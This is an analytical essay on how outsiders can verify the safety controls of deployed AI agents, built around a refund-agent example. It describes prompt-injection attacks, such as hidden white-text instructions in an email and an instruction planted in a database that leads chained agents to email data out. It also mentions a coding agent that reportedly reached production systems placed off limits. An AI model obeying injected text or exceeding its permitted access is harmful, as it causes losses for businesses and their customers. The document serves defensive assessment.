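# Verifying the safety controls of deployed AI agents: what outsiders can and cannot check

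## What control checklists certify, and how an AI agent differs

An AI agent is a system in which a trained model chooses and carries out actions through software tools, with limited human direction. Businesses use agents to write code, file expenses and answer customers. Outside parties such as insurers, auditors, customers and regulators have to judge an agent without running it. They have long used checklists to judge ordinary software. A control is a measure meant to prevent, limit, detect or reverse harm, such as a login check, a spending cap or a backup. A control checklist is a fixed list of controls for assessing an organisation or a system. The organisation often carries out the assessment itself.

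An online shop uses an AI agent for customer service. The agent reads customers' emails, looks up their orders and issues refunds of up to $100, while staff handle anything larger. When the shop applies for insurance, it states on a checklist that only the agent and two managers can open the order database, every action is logged, staff test the backups, and refunds are capped. These answers may all be true, but the underwriter, who decides whether to insure the shop and at what price, still has to work out what they imply about how the agent will handle the next thousand emails.

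### Who makes the statement, and who checks it

The most basic instrument is the insurance proposal form, a questionnaire that applicants fill in about themselves. *Mapping the coverage of security controls in cyber insurance proposal forms* (Woods, Agrafiotis and colleagues, 2017) compared the questions on 24 forms from British and American insurers and brokers with two standard catalogues of security controls. The evidence for the answers on a form is the applicant's word, though insurers commonly add an on-site audit or interviews with senior technology staff. These checks take time, and Woods and colleagues thought that growing demand from smaller businesses could push insurers to rely more heavily on the form alone.

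Brokers, who arrange cover between client and insurer, have their own lists. The broker Marsh settled on twelve areas, which Marsh McLennan's *Cyber resilience* (2022) sets out:

- multi-factor login
- email and web filtering
- secured and tested backups
- management of privileged accounts
- monitoring of laptops, servers and other devices
- patching
- incident response plans
- staff training
- hardening, meaning secure baseline settings
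- logging
- replacement or protection of outdated systems
- supplier risk

By then, insurers had made some of these controls a condition of cover. The twelve areas are based on a self-assessment of hundreds of questions, most of which allow only a yes or a no, according to Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments*. Marsh wrote that when companies in regulated industries worked through such lists, the effort was often "more about checking a box, than enhancing security".

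A SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report is an attestation, a formal statement that a company's controls meet stated criteria for security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. According to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), management describes the system and asserts in writing that the description is fair and the controls are suitable. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on those claims. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a specific date, as KirkpatrickPrice's *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* explains. A Type II report also covers how well the controls operated over a review period, and the accountant must describe the tests and their results. Type II is much stronger evidence because someone outside the company has examined how the controls worked over time.

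The auditor's opinion is about whether the controls gave reasonable assurance that the company met its own service commitments and system requirements. If a shop has made no commitments about how its agent decides on refunds, the auditor has little to test on that point. Management may also leave a supplier's controls out of the description, which accountants call the carve-out method. For an agent, the excluded supplier could well be the company that trained the model. The report is restricted to readers who know enough about the system, and about how it depends on other organisations, to notice such a gap.

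In certification, by contrast, a certifying body decides that a system or organisation conforms to a standard. The usual standard for information security is ISO/IEC 27001. The organisation chooses the scope, assesses its own risks and declares which controls from the standard's annex it applies, with reasons for any it leaves out. Auditors from the certifying body read the documents, interview staff and sample records. If the body is satisfied, it issues a certificate, normally for three years with yearly checks. The certificate covers a management system, meaning the way an organisation finds its security risks and deals with them. An ISO/IEC 27001 certificate on a shop's website is therefore decent evidence that someone there keeps a list of risks and works through it, but weak evidence about any one product the shop runs.

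Insurers can also check a few things without asking, by using outside-in scans, which are automated checks of what is visible from the internet, made without the organisation's help. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) says cyber insurers adopted these scans over the past decade because a scan takes minutes and makes small policies worth writing. The paper calls questionnaires "slow, rigid, and binary" and says policyholders often answer them wrongly, by mistake or on purpose. The lead author works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in more elaborate assessment, but the complaint about questionnaires is an old one in cyber insurance and the court files support it.

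### Three claims behind one "yes"

A tick on a checklist can stand for the claim that a control is in place (existence), that it works as described over time (operation), or that it is enough to keep harm acceptably low (adequacy).

Multi-factor login shows how a control can exist without operating, or operate without being adequate. It requires users to prove their identity in at least two ways, such as a password and a code from a device. The control exists once the company has bought it and switched it on somewhere. It operates if every administrator has to use it at every login, all year. Whether it is adequate depends on what the login protects and how attackers get in; a second factor does not stop a criminal who enters through an unpatched server. Marsh asks separately about remote access, administrator accounts and critical data, so that a company using multi-factor login for only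 some of them cannot give a single yes.

The American manufacturer International Control Services told its insurer, Travelers, that it used multi-factor login. According to the insurer's complaint, as described by JD Supra (2022), the chief executive had to sign a separate form attesting to this. Ransomware hit the company in May 2022, a month after the policy began. Travelers then alleged that the control protected only the firewall, according to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022). No court ruled on the allegation, because the two sides agreed that August to treat the policy as void from its inception (Insurance Journal, 2022). In Canada, the city of Hamilton's insurer denied a claim over a 2024 attack because the city had not finished putting multi-factor login in place, according to Global News' *Ontario city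 facing full $18.3M cyberattack bill after insurer denies claim* (2025). CHCH reported that the claim was for $5 million. In both disputes, the insurer objected that the control covered only part of the network, and it did so only after the attack.

The instruments rank fairly clearly on these three claims. A proposal form gives the applicant's word, mostly that controls exist. A SOC 2 Type I report adds an independent opinion on their design, and a Type II report adds one on their operation. None of the instruments establishes adequacy well, because a SOC 2 auditor measures it against the company's own commitments, and an organisation following ISO/IEC 27001 starts from its own view of its risks. This is tolerable, up to a point, for ordinary software. Engineers know what multi-factor login does, it works the same way every day, and insurers have years of claims to compare with applicants'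 answers, though it is less clear how well those answers predict losses.

Whether an agent's controls are adequate also depends on its job. Trout and colleagues contrast a certified agent that trades on its own for a brokerage with one that summarises documents inside a law firm. Even if both had the same model and safeguards, their possible losses would be very different. Trout and colleagues therefore want underwriters to ask whether an agent faces customers, whether it recommends actions or executes them, and how much human oversight it gets. The refund agent faces customers and issues refunds itself, and nobody reviews refunds below $100 beforehand.

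### What an agent consists of

Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into a model, a harness (the instructions and guardrails the model works under), tools and an environment. A slightly finer division is more useful for checking. It separates the written instructions from the surrounding software and counts the credentials (the keys and accounts the agent uses to log in) as their own part.

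| Part | In the refund agent | Configured or learned? |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Reads the email and picks the next step | Learned |
| Instructions | The refund policy, in plain language | Configured wording, learned effect |
| Surrounding software | Passes emails to the model, runs the actions it picks, keeps the log | Configured, unless it includes a trained filter |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund function | Configured; the model decides when to use them and with what values |
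| Credentials | Keys to the order database and the payment service | Configured |
| Environment | The mailbox and the systems within reach | Configured reach; strangers write much of the content |

A configured control works through code, permissions or infrastructure outside the model, so it applies whatever the model outputs. For example, a payment service can reject any refund above $100 requested with the agent's credentials, even if the model makes a mistake or is under attack. A learned control depends on trained behaviour that nobody wrote line by line, such as a model's refusals or a classifier's flagging of emails that look fraudulent. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) cites Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who compares making these models to growing something, because researchers set the conditions and cannot always predict the result.

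A checklist is most likely to mislead when it covers the agent's instructions. Suppose the shop instructs the agent never to refund an order the courier has marked as delivered. An auditor can read that instruction and confirm that it was in force all year, so on paper it looks just like the $100 cap. But the instruction only has an effect when the model follows it. The shop could turn it into a configured control by having the refund function check the courier's records and reject refunds for delivered orders. A tick on the checklist would then be much stronger evidence that those refunds are blocked.

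Prompt injection illustrates the difference. It is text hidden in material an agent reads that the agent treats as an instruction. For example, a line in white type at the foot of a complaint might tell the agent to approve the refund. Anthropic trains its models to recognise such text, monitors traffic for attacks and hires outsiders to attack its systems, but it states that these safeguards together do not guarantee protection. The refund cap holds against an injected email, but it may not be adequate, because a thousand wrongful refunds of $90 would total $90,000 without any of them exceeding the cap.

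### Same settings, different actions

An AI agent given the same input in the same state often behaves differently from one run to the next, whereas conventional software usually does the same thing. A language model generates its output piece by piece, usually choosing each piece with some randomness, which a setting called temperature controls. Setting the temperature to zero should remove this randomness, but when Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, did so for every model that allowed it and ran each task five times, outcomes still varied. They suggest possible causes in the supplier's computers, such as rounding differences that arise when the order of arithmetic changes with the number of other users on the same server.

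They measured consistency by averaging (2p − 1)² over tasks, where p is the share of runs in which an agent succeeded at a task. An agent scores 1 on a task if it succeeds in all five of five runs or fails in all five, but only 0.36 if it succeeds in four. Across 15 models, consistency on this measure was modest at best, and the newest models had not reliably improved. One of the two test sets simulated customer service tasks, including refunds and cancellations. In that set, the most common rule violation for all the models was a wrong charge or refund, though recent models committed far fewer violations overall. These counts are approximate because another model judged the violations.

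Other studies also found that agents vary between identical runs, by amounts that depend on the task. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), results changed between runs on 18% to 46% of 50 repeated tasks, depending on the model. On a larger set of 87 tasks, one of the models passed 24 at least once in five attempts, but only 12 every time. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) compared the actions agents took in 1,140 runs of six somewhat older models on simulated office tasks. On a scale from 0 to 1, similarity between runs was 0.87 for the choice and order of tools and 0.69 for the values passed to those tools. The score for values was even lower when the request was vague. Yagubyan found that the variation in values was mostly harmless, involving phrasing and search terms. The same may not be true for a refund function, where one of the values is the amount of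 money.

A learned control should therefore be described by how often it works. An agent can refuse a fraudulent claim in one run and fail to refuse it in the next, with no change in settings. A red-team test, a deliberate attempt to make a system fail in order to find weaknesses, can't show how often an attack succeeds if the tester tries it only once. To find out afterwards what happened in a particular case, an investigator needs a run record, which is a retained record of the model version, inputs, permissions, tool calls, approvals and actions of one agent run. The "actions logged" line on an ordinary checklist may cover much less.

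The model can also change. Most companies that deploy agents rent the model from a supplier, and suppliers replace their models often. *Looking Forward* (2025) lists drift in the model, through further training, as a cause of inconsistent behaviour, along with vague instructions and tools that return different results from day to day. Anthropic writes that a single model generation can meaningfully change what agents are able to do. Developers also build the surrounding software on assumptions about what the model cannot do unaided, and Anthropic says these assumptions become outdated as the model improves. In their comparison, Rabanser and colleagues kept the surrounding software the same on each test set and swapped only the model, and the rate of rule-breaking changed. It mostly fell with newer models, so an update may well leave the shop better off. The underwriter cannot tell from the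 form, because the access limits, log, backups, cap and instructions all stay the same and the shop can truthfully give the same answers as the year before.

Ordinary software also changes while in use, so checklists include questions about patching and change management. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model for a time, and Trout and colleagues include version control and evidence of roll-back among the things an underwriter should ask to see. An insurer could learn from good answers that the model changed and when, but not whether the agent now pays out on claims it used to turn down.

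## Which agent controls an outsider can check

An outsider can run a public scan of the shop's refund agent without permission, but other checks require access from the shop. The outsider can ask for documents, such as policies, plans and the agent's written instructions, and for read-only access to the configuration, which includes the settings, permissions and code around the model. A test account lets the outsider email a copy of the agent and request refunds without moving real money. Logs record what the agent and the connected systems did. Model internals, such as the trained weights, are the hardest to get, because a shop that rents its model does not have them either.

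### Twelve controls on the refund agent

Twelve common controls call for different access and leave different things unknown:

| Control | What enforces it | Least access needed | Evidence of existence and operation | What stays unknown about adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scoped credentials: the key opens order lookup and refunds only | Order database and payment service | Configuration, test account | List of permissions and its change history; failed attempts to open anything else | Whether the job needs even this much access |
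| Tool allowlist: two tools | Surrounding software | Configuration, test account | The list and its change history; a failed call to a third tool | Harm from the permitted tools |
| Payment cap: $100 a refund | Payment service | Test account, payment logs | A $101 request fails; no larger refund under the agent's key all year | Wrong payees, many small refunds |
| Network isolation | Firewall rules | Configuration, logs | The rules; a blocked test connection from inside; records of blocked traffic | Data that leaves by a permitted route, such as a reply to a customer |
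| Human approval gate above $100 | Payment service, which takes larger refunds only from a manager's account | Test account, logs | A test refund stays on hold; an approval on record for every large refund | Whether the manager read the case |
| Logging | Surrounding software and payment service | Logs, configuration | Payments match the agent's log entries; the agent's key cannot edit the log | Whether the entries explain why the agent paid |
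| Shutdown and revocation | Surrounding software stops runs; database and payment service cancel keys | Test account or a witnessed drill | No process or pending refund remains; the old key fails | Whether anyone notices trouble in time |
| Model-version pinning | Model supplier, following the shop's setting | Configuration, logs; supplier's records for proof | The same version identifier in the settings and in every logged run | How that version behaves, and what the supplier changes around it |
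| Input and output filters | Surrounding software routes the text; a trained classifier judges it | Configuration, logs | A verdict on record for every email and reply | Share of attacks the filter misses |
| Written instructions | Nothing outside the model | Documents | The text and its version history | How often the model follows them |
| Trained refusals | The model's training | Test account with many repeats; internals to explain the results | Refusal rates for one version on chosen cases | Rates on cases nobody tried |
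| Incident plan | Staff | Documents | A dated plan; records of drills | How staff act in a real incident |

To check most of these controls, an outsider needs the shop's cooperation more than the supplier's. A public scan reveals almost nothing about them. It might show that the order database accepts connections from anywhere on the internet, which would suggest poor network isolation, but it cannot show what the agent's key gives it access to. Even a specialist survey of permission systems from the user's side, *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), acknowledges that it could not determine exactly how closed-source agents work.

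The payment cap is the easiest control to check. The outsider requests a $100 refund from a test account and sees it go through, then requests $101 and sees it fail. To check that the cap held all year, the outsider can run one search of the payment service's records for refunds above $100 under the agent's key. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) advises companies to place controls as close as possible to the effect they limit. This also helps auditors, because if the cap sat in the surrounding software, the outsider would also have to show that no request could reach the payment service by another route.

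But the search covers only the agent's own key. Gong, Samawi and Medda (2026) make the general point in *Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* that complete records of the decisions a system handled do not prove that nothing happened outside that system. An outsider therefore also needs a list of every credential the agent can reach, including any that staff have left in files.

Verifying a shutdown takes more than one test. OpenAI treats stopping an agent and revoking its access as separate operations, since ending a task may leave a key valid at another service, and cancelling a key does not stop work already under way. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, proposes an independent verifier that checks for running processes, pending tasks and remaining access after a shutdown. The proposal is meant for test environments, but a shop could run the same checks. The verifier doesn't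 need to be able to do the agent's job. A pass confirms only the conditions it checked, and the checks need to be repeated if the configuration changes.

Version pinning is hard to prove, even though it looks like a simple setting. According to Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, most of what changes an agent's behaviour comes from outside the team that runs it. The team can show which version it requested, but only the supplier can show which version answered and whether the supplier changed its own safety filters in the meantime.

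### Filters and approval gates

Two rows of the table mix configured and learned parts, or configured and human ones, and a single tick hides the mixture.

The shop configures its system to send every email through a filter before the agent reads it and to log the verdict. An outsider can confirm both steps. The verdict comes from a trained classifier, which will miss some attacks. If the filter misses 2% of injected emails, and the misses are independent, an attacker who sends 100 different versions has about an 87% chance of getting at least one past it (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The checklist answer "input filter in place" would still be true. OpenAI's guide warns against relying on a reviewing model alone where an effect must never happen automatically.

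An approval gate is configured to hold a refund until a manager decides whether to approve it. An outsider can confirm that the gate holds refunds by submitting a test refund of $150. The logs show that a manager clicked "approve", but not whether the manager read the request, and a manager with forty requests in the queue may click without reading.

Whether a gate can stop the agent also depends on where it is. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, describes approval checkpoints in the software around the agent. A gate there stops the agent only while that software is the agent's only route to the payment service. A gate in the payment service itself applies whichever route the agent takes.

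*From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026) points out that an action may change after the manager approves it. The manager might approve sending $150 to one card, and the agent might then send it to another. To prevent this, Gong and colleagues built a prototype that ties each permission to the exact amount, recipient and payment route, and lets it work only once. The prototype rejected all eight attempts to substitute a recipient or route and all four attempts to reuse a permission. An outsider with a test account can check the shop's system by getting an approval, changing the card, and seeing whether the payment still goes through.

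### The control-boundary score

*From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turns this kind of analysis into a score that an underwriter could use. The score measures whether the agent had enforced limits. Two other scores concern evidence after a loss and insurance cover. Technical controls, such as a permission system that denies a request, count as evidence of enforced limits. Human review counts as partial evidence, and prompts and policies on their own are insufficient.

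- **0:** no enforceable boundary. The rules exist only in speech, in a prompt or in a policy, or do not exist at all.
- **1:** a partial boundary. Some technical or human controls exist, but they are incomplete, easy to bypass or hard to verify.
- **2:** an operational boundary. The controls are in use, repeatable, monitored and part of the normal workflow.
- **3:** a measured boundary. The organisation also monitors the controls continuously against set criteria and looks for drift and bypasses.

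The assessor scores each loss scenario separately for three ways the agent could go wrong: misuse by a legitimate user, misbehaviour by the model, and manipulation from outside. The final score is the lowest of these.

The payment service blocks a single $500 refund whether a dishonest customer requested it, the model made a mistake or an injected email triggered it, so a shop that monitors its refund cap could reasonably score 2. An $80 refund to the wrong person scores 0 if only the written instructions prevent it. A filter against injected text might raise the shop's score against outside manipulation to 1, but it wouldn't stop the model from confusing two customers called J. Smith. That failure would still score 0, and so would the scenario as a whole. The same agent can therefore score 2 for one loss and 0 for another, so an underwriter who sees only one number should ask which loss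 it refers to.

Leung and colleagues also count missing contract terms against the shop. They treat it as a weakness in the boundary itself if investigators would need records that only the model supplier holds and the contract doesn't require the supplier to keep those records and hand them over.

The score has not been validated. Leung and colleagues applied it to three publicly reported incidents, including the PocketOS deletion, in which a coding agent reportedly had access to production systems that its instructions put off limits. They had no insurance claims to test it on, and they leave it to future work to check whether different assessors would give the same scores. Assessors might disagree. Leung and colleagues gave a 1 to Air Canada's chatbot, which misinformed a customer about bereavement fares, because a correct policy existed, although nothing reliably tied the chatbot's answers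 to it. But their scale says that a boundary that exists only as policy should get 0. Their list of technical controls also includes guardrails that block prohibited outputs. Many guardrails are trained classifiers, so one assessor might count a filter as technical and another might not. Leung and colleagues add that once insurers reward a score of 2, applicants will have a reason to keep only the records that make them look good.

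I would still take the ranking of controls seriously, because it follows from how the controls work and needs no claims data.

### The rule of two

Some design rules are simple enough for an outsider to check directly. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) lists three properties and allows an agent at most two of them within one session:

- it processes untrustworthy inputs
- it has access to sensitive systems or private data
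- it changes something or communicates with the outside world

An agent that needs all three properties should not run on its own, and a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. For a prompt injection to do damage, hostile text has to reach the agent, and the agent has to have access to something valuable and be able to act on it or send it out. Removing any one property prevents the damage, even if the hostile text fools the model completely.

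The refund agent has all three properties. It reads emails from strangers, opens the order database and pays out money. The shop can't drop the first property without ignoring its customers, and an agent with no access to orders would be useless, so the shop has to restrict the third. In Meta's example of a travel assistant, a person confirms every booking or deposit. Here, a member of staff would have to confirm every refund, including those under $100, which would remove much of the reason for having the agent.

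There may be an easier way. Meta also accepts an email assistant that can write only to trusted recipients. Similarly, the shop could let the agent pay only the card used for the order and reply only to the address on the order. It is debatable whether this satisfies the rule, since money still leaves the shop without anyone's approval. An auditor will therefore have to use judgement on the third of the three yes-or-no questions.

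The rule offers protection against the worst consequences of prompt injection. Meta says that it does not cover an agent's own mistakes or excessive privileges, and that a user who blindly confirms a warning can defeat it. The rule also applies only within a single session. Leung and colleagues note that a hostile instruction stored in an agent's memory can persist into later sessions, so an outsider should check what the agent carries over from one email to the next.

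### Separating the plan from the email

CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, allows an agent to keep all three properties but controls how they interact. It separates control flow (which actions the agent takes, and in what order) from data flow (the values that pass through those actions). *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) describes its parts, and on the refund agent they would work roughly like this:

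1. A privileged model reads only the shop's own task description and writes a short program: find the order number, look up the order, establish the complaint, and pay if the policy allows it.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the customer's email and fills in the blanks, such as the order number.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its origin.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a security policy. One policy might be that the card number for a refund must come from the order database.

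*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) defines the main guarantee, control-flow integrity, as keeping the agent's actions within a plan that depends only on the user's instruction and other trusted information. Outside text can affect which branch of the plan the agent follows, but it cannot add a branch. An email that orders the agent to forward the customer list fails because the plan contains no such step. An email that falsely claims a parcel never arrived can still succeed because the plan has a branch for lost parcels. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) likewise notes that fixing the plan does not stop malicious content from shaping the values the plan uses.

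The labels and policies cover those values, but only the ones the policies test. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) gives the labels a mathematical basis. Changes to data labeled "untrusted" cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. In the paper's example of an email tool, the policy tests the subject and body of a message, so the guarantee covers those but not the recipient. An outsider who hears that an agent "uses CaMeL" still has to read the policies to learn which values they test.

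Those policies are awkward to write for a refund agent. Tallam and Miller (2025), who work for a security company, report in *Operationalizing CaMeL* that CaMeL by default rejects any action whose inputs contain untrusted data, even indirectly, and that it completed 67% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark under this strict policy. The order number in a refund comes from the customer's email, so the default would block practically every refund. The shop would have to loosen the policy, and the protection would then depend on how it did so. They also point out that CaMeL assumes an honest user. The shop has to be that user, because an agent that took its plan from the customer would let the customer decide what it may do.

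Another limit, described in *CaMeLoT* (2026), is that CaMeL's policies check actions one at a time and offer no general language for rules about a whole run. The payment service is therefore a better place to cap the number or total value of refunds.

The guarantee can also fail when agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. They had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents followed their plans correctly. But the coordinating agent pasted the summary, which included the planted instruction, into its request to the third agent. The third agent treated the whole request as coming from its trusted user and emailed the data to the outside address. Across their wider tests, attacks succeeded 12.9% of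 the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and 0.0% with a new protocol that keeps the labels attached between agents, though the agents completed fewer tasks under that protocol.

So an outsider cannot assess the whole system by assessing each agent separately. The problem is worse when the agents belong to different companies. If the refund agent exchanges messages with a courier's agent, the shop can't configure the courier's agent. Reid and colleagues find that in such arrangements the deploying organisation can use progressively fewer of the available controls.

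Where it holds, though, this is stronger evidence than a red-team test. A correct interpreter with the right policy blocks a forbidden action for every email anyone could write, while a test covers only the emails the testers thought of. This guarantee depends on the interpreter being correct, and Tallam and Miller note that CaMeL's safeguards rest on benchmark results and lack a formal proof. They also note that information can leak through side channels such as timing.

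### Fixed rules and the wrong payee

Lawyers writing for Data Protection Report come close to saying that code, which can give guarantees of this kind, should decide everything that matters. A security vendor had argued that agents have no fixed set of behaviours and choose their tools as they go. The lawyers reply that in most settings an agent should have fixed behaviours, that the company should define its workflows in advance, and that static logic (ordinary code) should control its use of tools. They compare this to the systems on modern airliners that prevent a pilot from banking too steeply. Some engineers frame the problem similarly. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) calls the gap between what agents can do and what they should do "an authorization problem, not an alignment problem".

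If that is right, the auditor can do the familiar work of reading the code, testing the limits and sampling the records. The lawyers don't draw this conclusion, and they say they might agree with the vendor that a SOC 2 report is not enough for AI. But the conclusion is a natural one, and a company with fixed workflows will be tempted to draw it.

Gong and colleagues provide some support by comparing three designs on 36 simulated attacks, including excessive amounts, switched recipients and expired permissions. An agent with direct access to payments let all 36 through, a design with checks in the agent's own software let through 20, and a separate control system outside the agent let through none. All three designs accepted the eight legitimate requests. The test used no live language model, and Gong and colleagues say that perfect scores are expected when a check is mandatory. The result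 shows that the mechanism works as built, but not how often real attacks would occur or what harm falls outside the rules.

Those who take the opposing view point out that an agent can cause harm without breaking any rule. OpenAI describes an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it. The vendor and the amount may both be within its limits, but nobody authorised it to sign a contract. *AC4A* (2026), which presents an access-control system for agents, states that such a system can keep an agent's actions within its permissions but cannot ensure that they are the correct actions. Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, likewise say that fixed rules can stop an agent from contacting an unapproved service but not from sharing too much data with an approved one. *Faramesh* (2026) goes further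 and argues that no check at the moment of execution can guarantee that an action matches the right intent unless the check interprets meaning or controls the agent's reasoning.

A refund under the cap tests both positions. Jane Smith buys a lamp for $80. A stranger emails the shop with her order number, says the lamp arrived broken and asks for the refund on a different card. The agent pays, and every configured control works: the agent's key is valid, the refund function is on the allowlist, $80 is below the cap and the payment is in the log.

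Advocates of static logic can rightly answer that much of what looks like a problem of judgement is a missing rule. In this case, the refund function should pay only the card that Jane used for the order. That rule takes a few lines of code, an outsider can test it in minutes, and it stops the stranger from getting the money. A second rule, that the email must come from the address on the order, makes it much harder for the agent to refund the wrong J. Smith by accident.

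But suppose Jane writes the email herself, and the lamp isn't broken. The money goes to the right card, but Jane isn't owed it. No record in the shop's systems shows whether the lamp is broken. The shop could ask for a photograph, but a model or an employee would have to judge it. Gifts and closed cards are also a problem, because the card on the order may no longer be the right place to send the money. Each exception the shop allows gives the stranger another way to try to get the money.

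Researchers have tested how much of a customer-service policy can be written as code. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) translated such policies into a logic language and blocked actions that broke them, including refunds with the wrong details. *NOMOS* (2026) automated the translation, but its compiler found candidate rules in only 6 of 8 sections of an airline's policy and 8 of 12 sections of a retailer's. Clauses missing from both the compiler's rules and the researchers' hand-written reference rules were neither enforced nor measured. *Think Before You Act* (2026) uses code to check what the records can answer, such as dates and amounts, and a model to review the rest. A model also wrote the code, which at first wrongly flagged 11.3% of correct changes in airline tasks, then 1.4% after one round of repairs. Because code can consistently apply a wrong rule, an auditor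 has to check coded rules against the policy they are supposed to express.

People also find it hard to predict what their rules will allow. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared rules that participants set in advance with approval of each action and with automatic review by a model. The rules set in advance let through more actions outside the assigned task than either alternative. A shop's engineers may well write better rules than the participants did, but they face the same difficulty.

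The lawyers are right about where the limits should go, and a shop that follows their advice will be safer and much easier to audit. But ordinary auditing would be enough only if the rules covered every harmful action, and they don't cover every harmful refund. Even in the airliner comparison, the pilot has some room for judgement during a landing, and in the shop the model makes that kind of judgement.

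In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) recommend that evaluators examine both how an agent behaves and which unauthorised effects remain possible. Outsiders can check the second more fully. OpenAI suggests asking for the "maximum completed effect", the most serious outcome an agent can produce before someone or something else must make an independent decision. If the only limit is $100 per refund, the refund agent has no such maximum, because it can keep issuing refunds. If the payment service also stops the agent at $2,000 a day until a manager intervenes, the shop can lose at most $2,000 a day in refunds, whatever the model does. An underwriter can verify that limit with a test account and use it to price the worst case. Whether the shop loses $40 or $2,000 on a typical day still depends on how the model handles emails like Jane's.

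## Whether checklists predict losses from ordinary software

An underwriter can set a sensible price without knowing how a system will behave on a given day, if enough similar customers have answered the same questions and some have later made claims. Brokers and insurers have begun to publish comparisons of customers' answers with their later claims for ordinary software. Some answers are associated with fewer claims, but a "yes" alone is a poor guide to what a company has in place.

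### Matching answers with claims

In 2023 the broker Marsh McLennan published a study, which it called an industry first, that matched clients' answers to its self-assessment with American claims from November 2020 to November 2021. Its analysts also counted notices of incidents that caused no insured loss. Of the self-assessment's twelve control areas, they kept the nine that should affect how often attacks succeed and left out backups, incident response plans and supplier risk.

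For each question they calculated a "signal strength":

signal strength = P(event | answered no) ÷ P(event | answered yes)

An event is a claim or a notice. A signal strength of 1 means the answer carries no information, and 2 means that companies answering no were twice as likely to have an event. The analysts converted answers on a scale to yes or no. For example, on one question about devices, they counted anything below 75% coverage as no.

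Hardening had by far the strongest signal, at 5.58. The question was whether the company's management tools enforce secure settings on its systems and reapply them. But 96% of companies answered yes, so the comparison rests on the few that answered no. Across all industries, 9.6% of companies had an event that year. If that rate holds for the companies that answered each question, simple arithmetic gives the event rates behind the ratios:

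| Control | Answered yes | Signal strength | Implied event rate after "yes" | Implied event rate after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tools enforce and reapply secure settings | 96% | 5.58 | 8.1% | 45.3% |
| Managed administrator rights on individual computers | 35% | 2.92 | 4.3% | 12.5% |
| Advanced endpoint security (monitoring of laptops and other devices) | 82% | 2.23 | 7.9% | 17.5% |
| High-severity flaws patched within 7 days (target) | 24% | 2.19 | 5.0% | 11.0% |
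| Yearly phishing tests for staff | 89% | 1.76 | 8.9% | 15.6% |
| Critical flaws patched within 7 days (target) | 53% | 1.57 | 7.6% | 11.9% |

A "no" on hardening is alarming but rare, so the question is mainly useful for finding a few bad risks. Because almost every company can answer "yes", that answer lowers the estimate only from 9.6% to 8.1%. A "yes" on patching high-severity flaws within a week nearly halves the estimate, because most companies don't manage that.

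It is hard to judge how reliable the 5.58 is, because Marsh McLennan did not state how many companies it studied. If there were 250, only ten would have answered no, and one event more or fewer among those ten would change the signal strength by about 1.2. With several thousand companies, the figure would be much more reliable. The companies that answered no also had an event rate of 45%, which is high enough to suggest that they had other problems besides their settings.

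The analysts looked at each control separately and warned against multiplying or adding the results, since companies that have one control tend to have others. The two patching questions show why this matters. Critical flaws are more dangerous than high-severity ones, yet the target for patching critical flaws was less strongly associated with fewer incidents. Computer Weekly's *Prioritise automated hardening over traditional cyber controls, says report* suggests that attackers exploit critical flaws too quickly for a seven-day target to help much. It may also be that only unusually well-run IT teams patch high-severity flaws within a week, and those teams avoid incidents for many reasons.

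An insurer can set prices without knowing which explanation is right, because a sign of a well-run IT team is as useful for pricing as a cause of fewer attacks. A company deciding what to buy does need to know, and so does anyone applying the result to a new kind of system, where the same sign may no longer indicate a well-run team.

The broker also has an interest in the answer. It sells advice on these controls and places the insurance that requires them, and in 2023 it was building a loss model from the results. In its announcement, Marsh McLennan (2023) described a "direct link" between the controls and reduced risk, but a correlation cannot support that claim.

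### Why multi-factor login looked weak

Most insurers put multi-factor login among their top three controls, but it was a weak predictor of events in the 2023 data. Requiring it for remote access had a signal strength of 1.25. The figure was 0.85 for administrator accounts and 0.84 for the most critical data, which means companies that answered yes to those questions had slightly more events than those that answered no. The signal was clearer, at 1.44, only for companies that answered yes to all three questions. Marsh McLennan concluded that the control helps only when a company applies it broadly.

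Studies of individual accounts find much larger effects. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (Woods and Seymour, 2024) cites a study of Microsoft accounts by Meyer and colleagues, in which multi-factor login cut the risk of compromise by 99%. Doerfler and colleagues found that checks tied to a user's device stopped 94% of phishing attacks and 76% of targeted attacks on Google accounts. Woods and Seymour offer several reasons why the claims show so little of this benefit. Companies may roll the control out unevenly, the broker's clients may be large organisations that face more capable attackers, and testing one control at a time can produce spurious results.

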